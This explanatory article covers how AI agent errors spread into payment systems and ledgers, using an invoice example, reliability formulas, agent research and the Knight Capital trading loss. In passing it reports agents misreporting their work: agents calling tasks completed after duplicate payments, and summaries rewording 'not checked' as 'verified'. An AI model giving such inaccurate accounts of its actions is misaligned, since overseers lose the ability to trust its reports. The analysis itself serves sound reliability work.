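# Error propagation when AI agents hand outputs directly to downstream systems

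## What does it mean for an agent's output to go straight into another system?

Error propagation is the spread of a mistake from one part of a system to other parts that rely on it. In one form, an AI agent makes a mistake and another machine acts on the agent's output before anyone checks it.

An agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools, such as searching a mailbox, looking something up in a database and then submitting a form. A chatbot's answer goes to a reader who may doubt it, but an agent's output often goes to a downstream system, which is any automated system that takes the output as its input and acts on it. Examples include a bank's payment system, a company's ledger and a stock exchange. The point where one component's output becomes the next one's input is called a handoff. Because agents act directly, a failure can lead to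 financial loss or the breakdown of a critical process, according to *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups.

Banks and large companies already handle many payments by straight-through processing, which takes a transaction from start to settlement with no manual step, so automatic handoffs are not reckless in themselves. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from the CPMI, an international committee of central banks, adds that nobody should have to re-key or reformat the data along the way. Items that fail the automated checks go to an exception queue, a list set aside for special handling. Everything else goes through at machine speed, so the reliability of the process depends on the quality of the checks.

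### One invoice, six steps

Imagine a company that has given an agent the job of paying its suppliers. An invoice for £18,400 arrives by email from Marlow Fixings, which sells the company steel brackets. The agent then works through six steps:

1. It reads the invoice and extracts the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount and the due date.
2. It matches the invoice to a purchase order, to confirm that the company ordered these brackets at this price.
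3. It looks in the supplier file and chooses the bank account to pay.
4. It writes the payment instruction, a structured message with a payee, an account number, an amount, a date and a reference.
5. It sends the instruction to the bank.
6. It posts the payment to the ledger, which now shows the invoice as settled.

Each step hands off to the next, but only steps 5 and 6 reach downstream systems. The company has placed a checkpoint before step 5. A checkpoint is any point where a person or a machine examines an output before it goes further. This one is a small program that inspects each instruction and puts defective ones in the exception queue. It also fails closed, which means that if it cannot complete a check, it stops and sends nothing.

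Suppose step 3 goes wrong. The supplier file also lists Marlow Fittings, an unrelated plumbing firm, and the agent picks that firm's account. The instruction now has Marlow Fixings' name but Marlow Fittings' account number. It passes the checkpoint, the bank pays, and the ledger shows the invoice as settled, although Marlow Fixings has received nothing.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which ordinary speech treats as the same thing. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define a failure as the event in which a system's delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, which is sensible wording because somebody has to decide where to stop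 looking for causes.

In the invoice case, the fault is the agent's mix-up of two similar names. One could also trace the fault further back, to the supplier file or to whoever let the agent search it by name instead of supplier number. The error is the wrong account number in the draft instruction. It causes no failure if something overwrites the number or the company cancels the payment before the instruction is delivered. The failure occurs at step 5, when the agent delivers an instruction that pays the wrong firm.

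Avižienis and colleagues also write that if component A supplies component B, a failure of A is an external fault for B and puts B into a wrong state in turn. The bank's system now holds an order to pay Marlow Fittings and carries it out. The ledger holds an entry for a debt that the company still owes. One wrong number has produced three wrong records, and the company can correct two of them itself, but not the payment.

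In British law, the bank has not failed. Under regulation 90 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a payment that goes to the account number in the order counts as correctly executed, even if the customer gave the wrong number, and even if they also gave the right name. The bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money. If it cannot, it must, on written request, give the payer the information it has so that the payer can claim repayment. Other rules may apply after a fraud. So each downstream system can do its job properly by its own rules while the supplier still goes unpaid.

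The payment has now reached finality, the point after which a transaction cannot be undone without the recipient's consent or a legal order. The only remedy left is compensation, a new action that offsets the earlier one without erasing it. For example, Marlow Fittings could send the money back.

### Right format, wrong content

The checkpoint before step 5 is a format check. It compares the instruction with a schema, a template that lists the required fields and the kind of value each may hold. The instruction goes to the exception queue if the account number is missing or a digit short, or if the amount field contains words. Some account numbers also include check digits, calculated from the other digits, which catch most typing errors.

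Marlow Fittings' account number passes all of these tests because it is a valid account number. It is even in the supplier file. It is wrong here because this invoice came from someone else, and the template has no place to record that. A mistake with the correct format but the wrong content is called a semantic error. A stricter rule could catch this one by requiring the account to belong to the supplier on the purchase order. But someone has to think of each such rule beforehand, and this one helps only if the agent matched the purchase order correctly.

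Language models now make few format errors, so a format check catches little. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) had 21 models fill in templates from a set of sources. The model with the best overall result, GPT-5.4, scored 99.3% for fitting the template and 46.9% for getting every field right. The best model on ordinary text got 83.0% of individual values exactly right, and the best on text recovered from page images got 67.2%. These figures probably overstate the danger to a payment, because the scoring was strict ("United States" for "American" counted as wrong), the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, and stronger models have appeared since. These caveats don't explain the gap between form and content as easily. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap in one subject area, where 90%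 of the outputs were valid but only 12.5% passed a test of their content.

An agent can receive semantic errors as well as pass them on. If a search of the supplier file wrongly returns the record for Marlow Fittings, the agent gets a well-formed record and no warning. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted faults in the tools that agents use and ran 1,920 trials with six models. When a tool reported an error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When the tool returned a wrong value in the right form, they did so in 58.8%. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detected faults, since they also reported problems 26.8% of the time when there were none. A prompt that asked for a check after every call did not close the gap between the two kinds of fault.

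The company might add a second model to review each instruction, but if the reviewer works from the same search result, it may well accept the same wrong match. That would be a correlated error, a mistake that two components tend to make on the same cases, so one fails to catch the other's error.

### How an agent differs from a fixed program

Conventional programs, which follow steps that a programmer fixed in advance, can also make errors such as paying the wrong account. But engineers have standard remedies for such programs, which include making retries safe, checking that stored data is intact, and restoring a saved state after a fault. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, argue that agents make all of these remedies harder to rely on.

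Suppose the agent sends its instruction and the connection times out. The bank may never have received the instruction, it may have paid but the reply was lost, or the instruction may still be on its way. The agent cannot tell which is true from the timeout alone. If it sends the instruction again, it may pay twice, and if it gives up, it may not pay at all. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label attached to an instruction so that the receiving system recognises a repeat and does not carry it out twice.

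A fixed program can resend exactly the request it stored, but an agent's model writes the request anew and may put "Inv. 2291" where the first version had "Invoice 2291". This is a problem if the key depends on the wording. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a scheme in which software computes the key as a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and the approximate time. Changing one character of the content changes the hash, so the bank's system treats the repeat as a new payment. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same thing can happen after engineers restore an agent from a saved state.

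In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested agents against simulated services, including billing and email, in which requests timed out or arrived twice. When every service accepted idempotency keys, the share of runs with a duplicated action fell from 28% to 4%. Among retries made while the first request was still in transit, none of the 432 that reused the original key caused a duplicate, while both of the retries for which the agent made up a new key did. The more common mistake was sending the first request with no key, which happened 56 times and led to a duplicate in 68% of those cases.

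The danger from rewriting was small in Li's tests, where the agent supplied the key itself and nearly always kept it. It should be larger where software derives the key from the agent's wording. Li suggests that the software around the model hold one key per intended action and override any other key the model supplies on a retry. For the company, that would mean one key per invoice. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent still reported the task as completed.

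Stored notes are a separate problem. An agent often keeps its notes as prose summaries of earlier work, and it can make a true note false by rewording it. Wang and colleagues mention a summary that turns "not checked" into "verified". In the invoice case, the agent might note in March that Marlow Fixings has emailed new bank details and that nobody has yet confirmed them by phone. If the agent drops that caveat when it condenses its notes in April, every later payment goes to the new account. Conventional tests for damaged data would not catch the error, because they check only whether a record has changed since someone saved it. Fixed programs can also read false data, such as a number a clerk has mistyped, but a program that copies a field does not reword it.

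*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a related case in a personal-assistant system in daily use. A bug saved a web error page among the system's stored data. A language model later read the page, treated it as news, and wrote an industry analysis about a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system sent the analysis to its user as a routine digest, and all the automated tests passed. Wu, who built and runs the system, reports four incidents of this type over eight weeks. They show that such errors occur outside the laboratory, but not how often they occur in other systems.

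Restoring a saved state doesn't reverse a payment. If the company resets the agent to Tuesday morning, it gets back Tuesday morning's notes and drafts, but Marlow Fittings still has the £18,400. The reset agent also has no record of having paid, so it may pay again unless a separate log exists. Wang and colleagues report that agent software often fails to record which actions have already taken effect in outside systems. Any program that sends payments through a bank has the problem that a reset doesn't return the money. An agent makes this worse because it chooses its actions as it goes, so nobody can prepare a compensating action for every one it might choose. Compensation also doesn't fully undo the error. Li still counts a refunded duplicate payment as a duplicate, because the customer did pay twice.

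### Stopping the flow and finding the damage

Two controls are the main defences against errors of this kind. A circuit breaker automatically stops a flow of actions when it crosses a preset limit, say fifty payments in an hour or £200,000 in a day. It limits how much can go wrong before a stop, which matters most in a runaway like the one at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. It doesn't check whether each payment is correct, so a single payment of £18,400 to Marlow Fittings passes well under the limit. Reconciliation finds errors after they have happened, by comparing two separately kept records of the same events and explaining every difference. The CPMI specifies that the two sets of records come from different entities. This matters for the invoice because the ledger names Marlow Fixings as paid only because the agent made that entry. The bank's own record shows which account received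 the money, so a comparison that includes account numbers will expose the mismatch, although the money will already have gone.

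## How fast do errors grow along a chain of automated steps?

An error rate that looks harmless at one step can become serious over a whole process, depending on how the steps connect. Errors can add up along a chain, level off where later steps repair some of them, spread from one record to everything that uses it, or feed back into their own causes. Simple formulas describe all four patterns, but real agents break some of the formulas' assumptions.

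### Errors that add up

Suppose each of the six steps in the invoice process goes right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all six go right is 0.99⁶, or 94.1%. The other 5.9% of invoices, about 585 in every 10,000, contain at least one error. In general, if each of n independent steps goes right with probability p, the chance that they all go right is pⁿ.

When error rates are small, adding them gives nearly the chain's overall error rate (six steps at 1% each give about 6%), so a step with a much higher error rate than the others accounts for most of the total. If five steps are each right 99.9% of the time and the sixth, choosing the bank account, is right only 95% of the time, 5.5% of invoices go wrong. Perfecting the other five steps would reduce that only to 5%.

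*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to calculate how many steps a run can have before the chance of completing it without error falls to some level s. This number is ln(s)/ln(p). With a 99% success rate per step, the chance falls to one half after 69 steps, and with 99.9% it falls to one half after 693. A gain of 0.9 percentage points therefore makes the possible run ten times as long. By the same arithmetic, to get no more than one wrong invoice in 10,000, the company would need each of its six steps to fail only about once in 60,000 attempts.

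This formula counts any error at any step as a failure, which overstates the harm, since a due date that is wrong by one day may cause none. It also leaves out the possibility that a later step corrects the error.

### Errors that later steps repair

The agent might match an invoice to the wrong purchase order in step 2, then notice in step 3 that the supplier numbers differ and go back. Suppose each step makes a correct invoice wrong with probability a and corrects a wrong one with probability r. If a share x of invoices is wrong before a step, the share afterwards is x(1 − r) + (1 − x)a. The share stops changing at x = a/(a + r), where each step adds as many errors as it repairs. With a = 0.01 and r = 0.2, this share is 0.01/0.21, or about 4.8%.

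| Number of steps | Wrong, without repair | Wrong, with repair |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 4.8% |

A modest ability to repair errors helps a long process far more than a short one. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that asking a model to reconsider can also spoil correct answers, and recommends that evaluations count both the repaired errors and the spoiled answers.

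Suppose the company gets its 20% repair rate by telling the agent to reconsider at every step, and the agent spoils an extra 2% of correct invoices each time. Then a rises to about 0.03, and the error share eventually levels off at 13%. After the six steps of the invoice process, 10.3% of invoices are wrong, compared with 5.9% if the agent had never reconsidered. Reconsidering lowers the error share only in chains of fourteen steps or more. In the invoice process, any repair also has to come before step 5, because the agent cannot repair a payment once it is final.

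### One wrong record, many wrong payments

Both formulas so far treat each invoice separately. But suppose the agent confuses the two firms once and saves Marlow Fittings' account number in the supplier file as the account for Marlow Fixings. Every later payment meant for Marlow Fixings then goes to Marlow Fittings, even though the agent makes no further mistake.

The loss is roughly the number of payments a week, times their average value, times the number of weeks until they stop. If the company pays Marlow Fixings two invoices a week of £18,400 each, it misdirects £36,800 a week. If it discovers the problem only when the supplier complains after six weeks, it has misdirected £220,800. If a daily reconciliation exposes the first wrong payment, it has misdirected £18,400.

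This growth is linear, but it can be steep. If a company makes 100 payments an hour averaging £2,000, a wrong setting that affects every supplier misdirects £200,000 an hour. The company can't reduce the number or value of its payments much without slowing its business, so it can mainly control how long the error lasts.

Repetition also makes the error harder to spot. A rule that flags accounts the company has never paid would stop the first payment to the wrong account. If someone approves that payment anyway, the account then has a payment history, and the rule no longer flags later payments to it.

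### Errors that feed back

Suppose the agent judges prices by comparing them with earlier payments. An overpayment of £1,000 raises the average, so the agent accepts the next invoice at £500 too much, the one after at £250 too much, and so on. Each error is half the previous one, so the feedback gain, g, is 0.5. The total error is £1,000 + £500 + £250 + … = £2,000, twice the original error.

For any gain g below 1, the total effect is 1/(1 − g) times the original error. A gain of 0.9 multiplies the error by 10, and a gain of 0.99 multiplies it by 100. At a gain of exactly 1, every round adds as much as the one before, so the total keeps growing. Above 1, each round adds more than the last. A process can therefore run for months without trouble at a gain of 0.8, then accumulate errors without limit after a change that looks minor but raises the gain to 1 or more.

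Retries can create this kind of loop. Suppose an agent tries a payment request three times, the payment software beneath it sends each of those attempts three times, and the gateway to the bank does the same. If every attempt fails, the bank receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. An idempotency key should ensure that the bank pays only once, but its system still has to handle all 27. If the system was failing because of overload, the extra requests cause more failures, which cause more retries. Letting only one layer retry reduces the 27 requests to three.

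A cap on the number of rounds keeps the total finite whatever the gain. With a gain of 1.2 and a limit of three further rounds, the total is 5.4 times the original error. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends this sum to groups of agents that send each other messages. It replaces g with a matrix W, which records how strongly each agent's error carries over into the output of each agent that reads it. W² covers routes of two handoffs, W³ covers routes of three, and adding up the powers gives the effect on the final answer. The sum always ends because the agents exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds.

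An agent's own earlier outputs can also feed back into its later steps. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The models had to answer without reasoning first. Nearly all got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have been 86%.

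To find out why, the researchers edited the models' record of earlier turns. Even with an error-free record, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone did some harm. The more false totals they put in the record, the further accuracy fell. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason before they answer did not. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps these reasoning models could carry out in a single turn. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100, and the next best, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. These figures are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. For a company that uses a cheaper model without reasoning, the experiment is a good reason to start every invoice with a clean history.

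### When two checks miss the same errors

Companies often add a second check to catch errors that the first one misses, but it helps less if both checks tend to miss the same errors. Suppose 100 wrong invoices go through two checks that each catch 90% of errors on their own. The first check misses 10. If the second check's misses are independent of the first's, it catches nine of those 10, and one gets through. But the invoices that the first check misses may be harder to catch. If the second check catches only half of them, five get through.

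Testing the checks separately would not reveal this. The second check still catches 90 of the 100 errors, but the first had already caught 85 of those. Of the 585 wrong invoices in 10,000, about six get through if the checks are independent and 29 if they are correlated. To tell which case applies, the company has to count the errors that both checks miss.

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 false figures in the work of four agents that write financial reports in sequence. They then looked for the figures with two detectors, a language model with no access to the sources and a fixed program that compared figures with reference data. In the first agent's output, the model missed 28.0% and the program missed 8.1%. If these misses were independent, both detectors would miss the same figure 2.3% of the time, which matches the observed rate. In the fourth agent's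 output, the model missed 49.1% and the program missed 32.9%. Independent misses would then overlap on 16.2% of the figures, but both detectors missed 23.7%.

Independence therefore held when the false figures were newly planted but failed once the agents had used them in calculations and prose. Part of the excess may be due to figures that had disappeared before a detector could find them. In a related run with no checks, about 39% of the planted figures were missing from the final report.

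Singh and Pawar also put the same number-matching program at each of the three handoffs, where it missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the false figures. If those misses were independent, 10.6% of the figures would get past all three copies, but 23.1% did. The second and third copies together caught only about 6% of what the first had missed, compared with the 57% expected if the misses were independent. Singh and Pawar instead compare the predicted 10.6% with the 16.2% of figures that survived in the final report, and attribute the gap to rounding, reformatting and changes of unit. That explanation fits, because if one copy of a program fails to recognise the form in which a figure is written, the other copies usually will too.

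### Do long tasks fail at a constant rate?

In the formula pⁿ, n is the number of steps, but the best-known data on long agent tasks measures task length in time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and has agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time the task takes people. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

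Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant rate of failure for each minute a human would need for the task explains these results about as well as METR's own curve, and more simply. The horizon would then be a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, since doubling the length squares the chance of success. Ord reasoned that a long task consists of many subtasks, and that failing any of them fails the whole task.

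A constant error rate also means that an agent can be highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. Its 99% horizon would be about one seventieth of its 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon would be 0.32 of the 50% one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. By March 2026, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, METR had put them at about 20 and 55 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. The predicted ratio lies between these two estimates for the same model, so this comparison can't do much to confirm or refute it.

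In February 2026 Ord changed his mind, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has survived the early part of a task. He drew on a new analysis that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter lets the failure rate change during a task. A shape of 1 means a constant rate, and a shape below 1 means a falling one. Every model had a shape clearly below 1, mostly near 0.6, and humans had a shape of about 0.37.

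The choice of curve greatly affects the predicted failure rate on short tasks. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and processes invoices that would each take a clerk five minutes, a constant failure rate predicts about 14 failures in 10,000 invoices, while a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 predicts about 170. Neither is a real estimate for invoices, because both apply a curve for software tasks far from its 50% point. But Ord found a similar gap between the Weibull curve and METR's. Their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20, although they fit the data about equally well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

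Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then showed mathematically that a curve of success against task length cannot establish that failure rates fall within a task. Tasks differ in difficulty, so the overall failure rate can fall even when each task's rate is constant. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant 1% chance of failure per step and the other half a constant 20%. At the first step, 10.5% of runs fail. After ten steps, most of the hard tasks have already failed, and only 3.0% of the remaining runs fail at the next step. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 essay.

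Running the same task several times helps to separate hard tasks from bad luck. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence of a falling rate, and for several of the strongest models the results suggested a rising one. This interpretation also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as they would be as a separate short task.

Zhao tested that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic and found that it did not hold. When Qwen3-8B did a 24-step task, it got every step right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps formed the first half of a 48-step task, it got them all right in 573 of 800. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did the first 48 steps correctly 31.5 percentage points less often when the task had 96 steps. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which for Qwen3-8B added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that models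 read). When Zhao gave that model the correct halfway value and set the second half as a new task, its error rate fell back to the level of a short task. This remedy depends on a checkpoint that can verify the halfway value. Both models were fairly small and the exercise was artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents doing real work.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's horizons and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. This is also a problem for measuring failures per human minute, because the rate can hardly be constant if some minutes add almost no difficulty. Whether failure rates rise, fall or stay level within real agent tasks remains unknown, and horizon curves alone can't settle it.

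The length of tasks that AI models can finish, called their time horizon, is still growing quickly. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that changing how the human completion times were treated moved the doubling time by less than 10% but could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the trend is more reliable than the individual figures.

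Agents' time horizons are also much longer on benchmarks than at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI finds in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while a supplier's invoice often has neither quality. A week-long benchmark horizon is therefore no reason to assume that an agent will process a five-minute invoice correctly 9,999 times in 10,000.

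### A million steps without an error

If every step has to succeed, one way to complete a long chain is to make each step far more reliable than a single answer from the model. MAKER, a system described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), does this by splitting a task into single steps and sampling the model repeatedly on each one. It accepts the first answer to get k votes ahead of every other.

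Voting on each step can make very long runs reliable with only a few calls to the model per step. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time and its wrong answers to a given step are all the same, which is the worst case for voting. If voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 steps, so a run of a million steps has only a 36% chance of being faultless. With a lead of four votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million steps, and the chance of a faultless run rises to 99%, using about four calls per step. A model that is right only 90% of the time needs a lead of eight votes and about ten calls per step to reach 98%. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the number of calls per step stays manageable even for a million steps.

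*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) fits this result into a general theory in which cross-checking shrinks the error at each stage towards a floor near zero, whose height depends on whether the votes are independent. In the invoice process, requiring a lead of three votes at each step would in theory cut the wrong invoices from 585 in 10,000 to about six in a million. But suppose the agent consistently mistakes Marlow Fittings for Marlow Fixings on 10 invoices in every 10,000. No number of votes would correct those 10, and the unanimous results would make the wrong answers look certain.

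Agents do fail repeatedly on the same tasks. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a similar finding that repeated runs of the same task by the same model all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Sinha and colleagues found that combining several parallel answers in their running-total task helped less than using a larger model.

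Voting works best on small steps where the model's mistakes are random. It also has to happen before anything leaves the company. For example, the agent can choose a bank account four times and compare the answers before it sends the single payment.

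## What happened at Knight Capital, and which control would have stopped it?

Knight Capital was an American trading firm that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its automated systems began making trades that no customer had asked for. Within 45 minutes Knight held billions of dollars of unwanted positions, on which it eventually lost more than $460 million. The most detailed public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight accepted the settlement without admitting or denying the findings.

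### Parent orders and child orders

SMARS, the system that failed, was a router that sent Knight's orders to exchanges and other trading venues. Knight's other systems passed it parent orders, each for the full number of shares wanted. SMARS filled a parent order by sending out one or more child orders, depending on how many shares were available. For a parent order of 500 shares, it might send child orders for 200 shares to one exchange and 300 to another. It had to stop once the parent order was filled, so it needed a running count of the shares already bought.

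SMARS had an old function, Power Peg, that originally kept such a count. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it, and did not retest Power Peg afterward. Power Peg could still send child orders, but it no longer had a working count to make it stop. It did no harm for seven years because nothing activated it.

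### The missed server

In the summer of 2012 Knight wrote new SMARS code for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start for small investors' orders. The new code identified qualifying orders by a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. Knight reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. It planned to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that the flag would activate only the new code.

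From 27 July, Knight's technicians copied the new code to the eight SMARS servers in stages, but one technician missed a server. Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed. An order with the flag was correctly formatted for all eight servers, but it now activated the new code on seven of them and still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

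The first signs came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending staff e-mails that mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Orders for early trading triggered the e-mails. The system sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth sent child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold for the customer. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass that information to SMARS.

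Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This rollback, a common response to a faulty release, restored the version that contained the fault. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too, and more parent orders set off streams of unwanted trades.

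### How fast the damage grew

Knight's system turned 212 small customer orders into about 4 million trades, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. That is nearly 1,500 trades a second, and about 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

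Knight's loss averaged about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes. Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman's *Preventing Crashes* gives the same figure. The loss did not build up evenly, because the rollback probably made the trading faster partway through, and the loss became final only when Knight got rid of its positions. Still, as with a wrong account number in the supplier file, the loss depended mainly on how long the error lasted.

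The unwanted trades also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Some other investors therefore got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

### Why the existing controls did not stop it

Knight had several safeguards and sources of warning, but those that could block orders did not cover the faulty ones. The others only detected the problem.

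| Control or warning | What it covered | Could it block orders? | Why it did not stop these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before the router | Customers' parent orders | Yes | The parent orders were correct, and the error arose later |
| Price cap | The limit price on a parent order and its child orders | Only on price | It did not apply to these 212 orders, and it did not limit how many child orders went out |
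| Record of filled orders | Whether a parent order was complete | No | The information did not reach the router |
| E-mails before the open | An error mentioning Power Peg | No | Staff generally did not read them |
| $2 million account limit | Trades that matched no unfilled parent order | No | Knight had not connected the limit to any automatic control |
| Position monitor | Knight's positions after trades | No | It relied on people to notice a problem and act |

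The checks before the router were in the customer interface, the order management system and the system that filled some customer orders inside Knight. The 212 parent orders were ordinary, so they passed these checks. The price cap kept an order's limit price within 9.5% of the best price in the market when the parent order arrived. It did not apply to customers' pre-market orders for the opening auction, and all 212 were orders of this kind. Even if it had applied, the router could have sent any number of child orders at prices inside the cap.

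The account with the $2 million limit, known as the 33 Account, was more directly involved in the failure. It temporarily held several kinds of positions, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a parent order. Once a customer order was filled, every further trade was of this kind. The account's position grew far beyond the limit, but the router kept trading.

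By a rough calculation, that $2 million limit could have helped within seconds. Knight's final positions totaled $6.65 billion, counting both shares owned and shares owed. Spread evenly over 45 minutes, that is about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed the limit in less than one second. This assumes that the account started empty and received all the unwanted positions, and that they grew at a constant rate. They probably grew more slowly at first, when only one server was faulty, but even at a tenth of the average rate, the account would have passed the limit in about eight seconds.

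Knight's loss was about 7% of its final positions. At the same ratio, it would have lost about $140,000 if trading had stopped automatically at $2 million in positions. The loss might have been lower, since a small position moves prices less, or higher, if thousands of child orders had already gone out when the stop took effect.

At the open, senior staff saw in PMON that large positions were building up in the 33 Account. PMON was a monitoring tool that showed positions only after trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate that morning. Because the 33 Account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones had come from.

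Knight used automatic stops elsewhere, but the router had nothing similar. The SEC noted that one trading group had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

### What the Market Access Rule requires

The SEC penalised Knight under Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, which it had adopted in November 2010. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the SEC applied the rule to brokers that trade directly on an exchange and to brokers that give their customers such access. The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires two kinds of financial control:

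- Brokers must reject orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a credit or capital limit set in advance.
- Brokers must reject erroneous orders, meaning those that exceed suitable limits on price or size, singly or over a short period, or that appear to be duplicates.

Brokers must keep these controls under their "direct and exclusive control" and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. SEC staff later explained in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that manual checks are enough only if a trade is manual from start to finish. If carrying out the trade involves an electronic system, the broker needs automated checks that act before the order reaches the market. A monitor like PMON therefore cannot meet this requirement, however closely people watch it.

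The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate check immediately before orders left the firm. Knight's router, SMARS, created the child orders after every earlier check had finished, so only a control between the router and the market could catch a SMARS error. The SEC gave the example of a control that compares the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. Its other main criticism was that Knight had no firm-wide capital limit that automatically blocked new orders.

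The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit, said brokers should ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm. In their first assessment under the rule, Knight's compliance staff mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They concluded that Knight complied, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

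These requirements are still in force, and the SEC has proposed only a small change to the Market Access Rule. In June 2026, it proposed abolishing Rule 611, a separate rule that protects investors from trades at worse prices than those displayed on other exchanges, in *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS*. The Market Access Rule exempts brokers from most of its requirements when they route orders on behalf of an exchange to comply with Rule 611, and the SEC would remove that exemption. It would not change the limits on capital or the checks for erroneous orders. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reports that a senior SEC official said in October that Rule 611 would probably end in the first quarter of 2027.

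### The earlier loss

Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in a similar way ten months earlier. In October 2011, it used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. When trading began that Monday, one of its market-making desks, which continuously offer to buy and sell shares, was still using the test data to generate prices.

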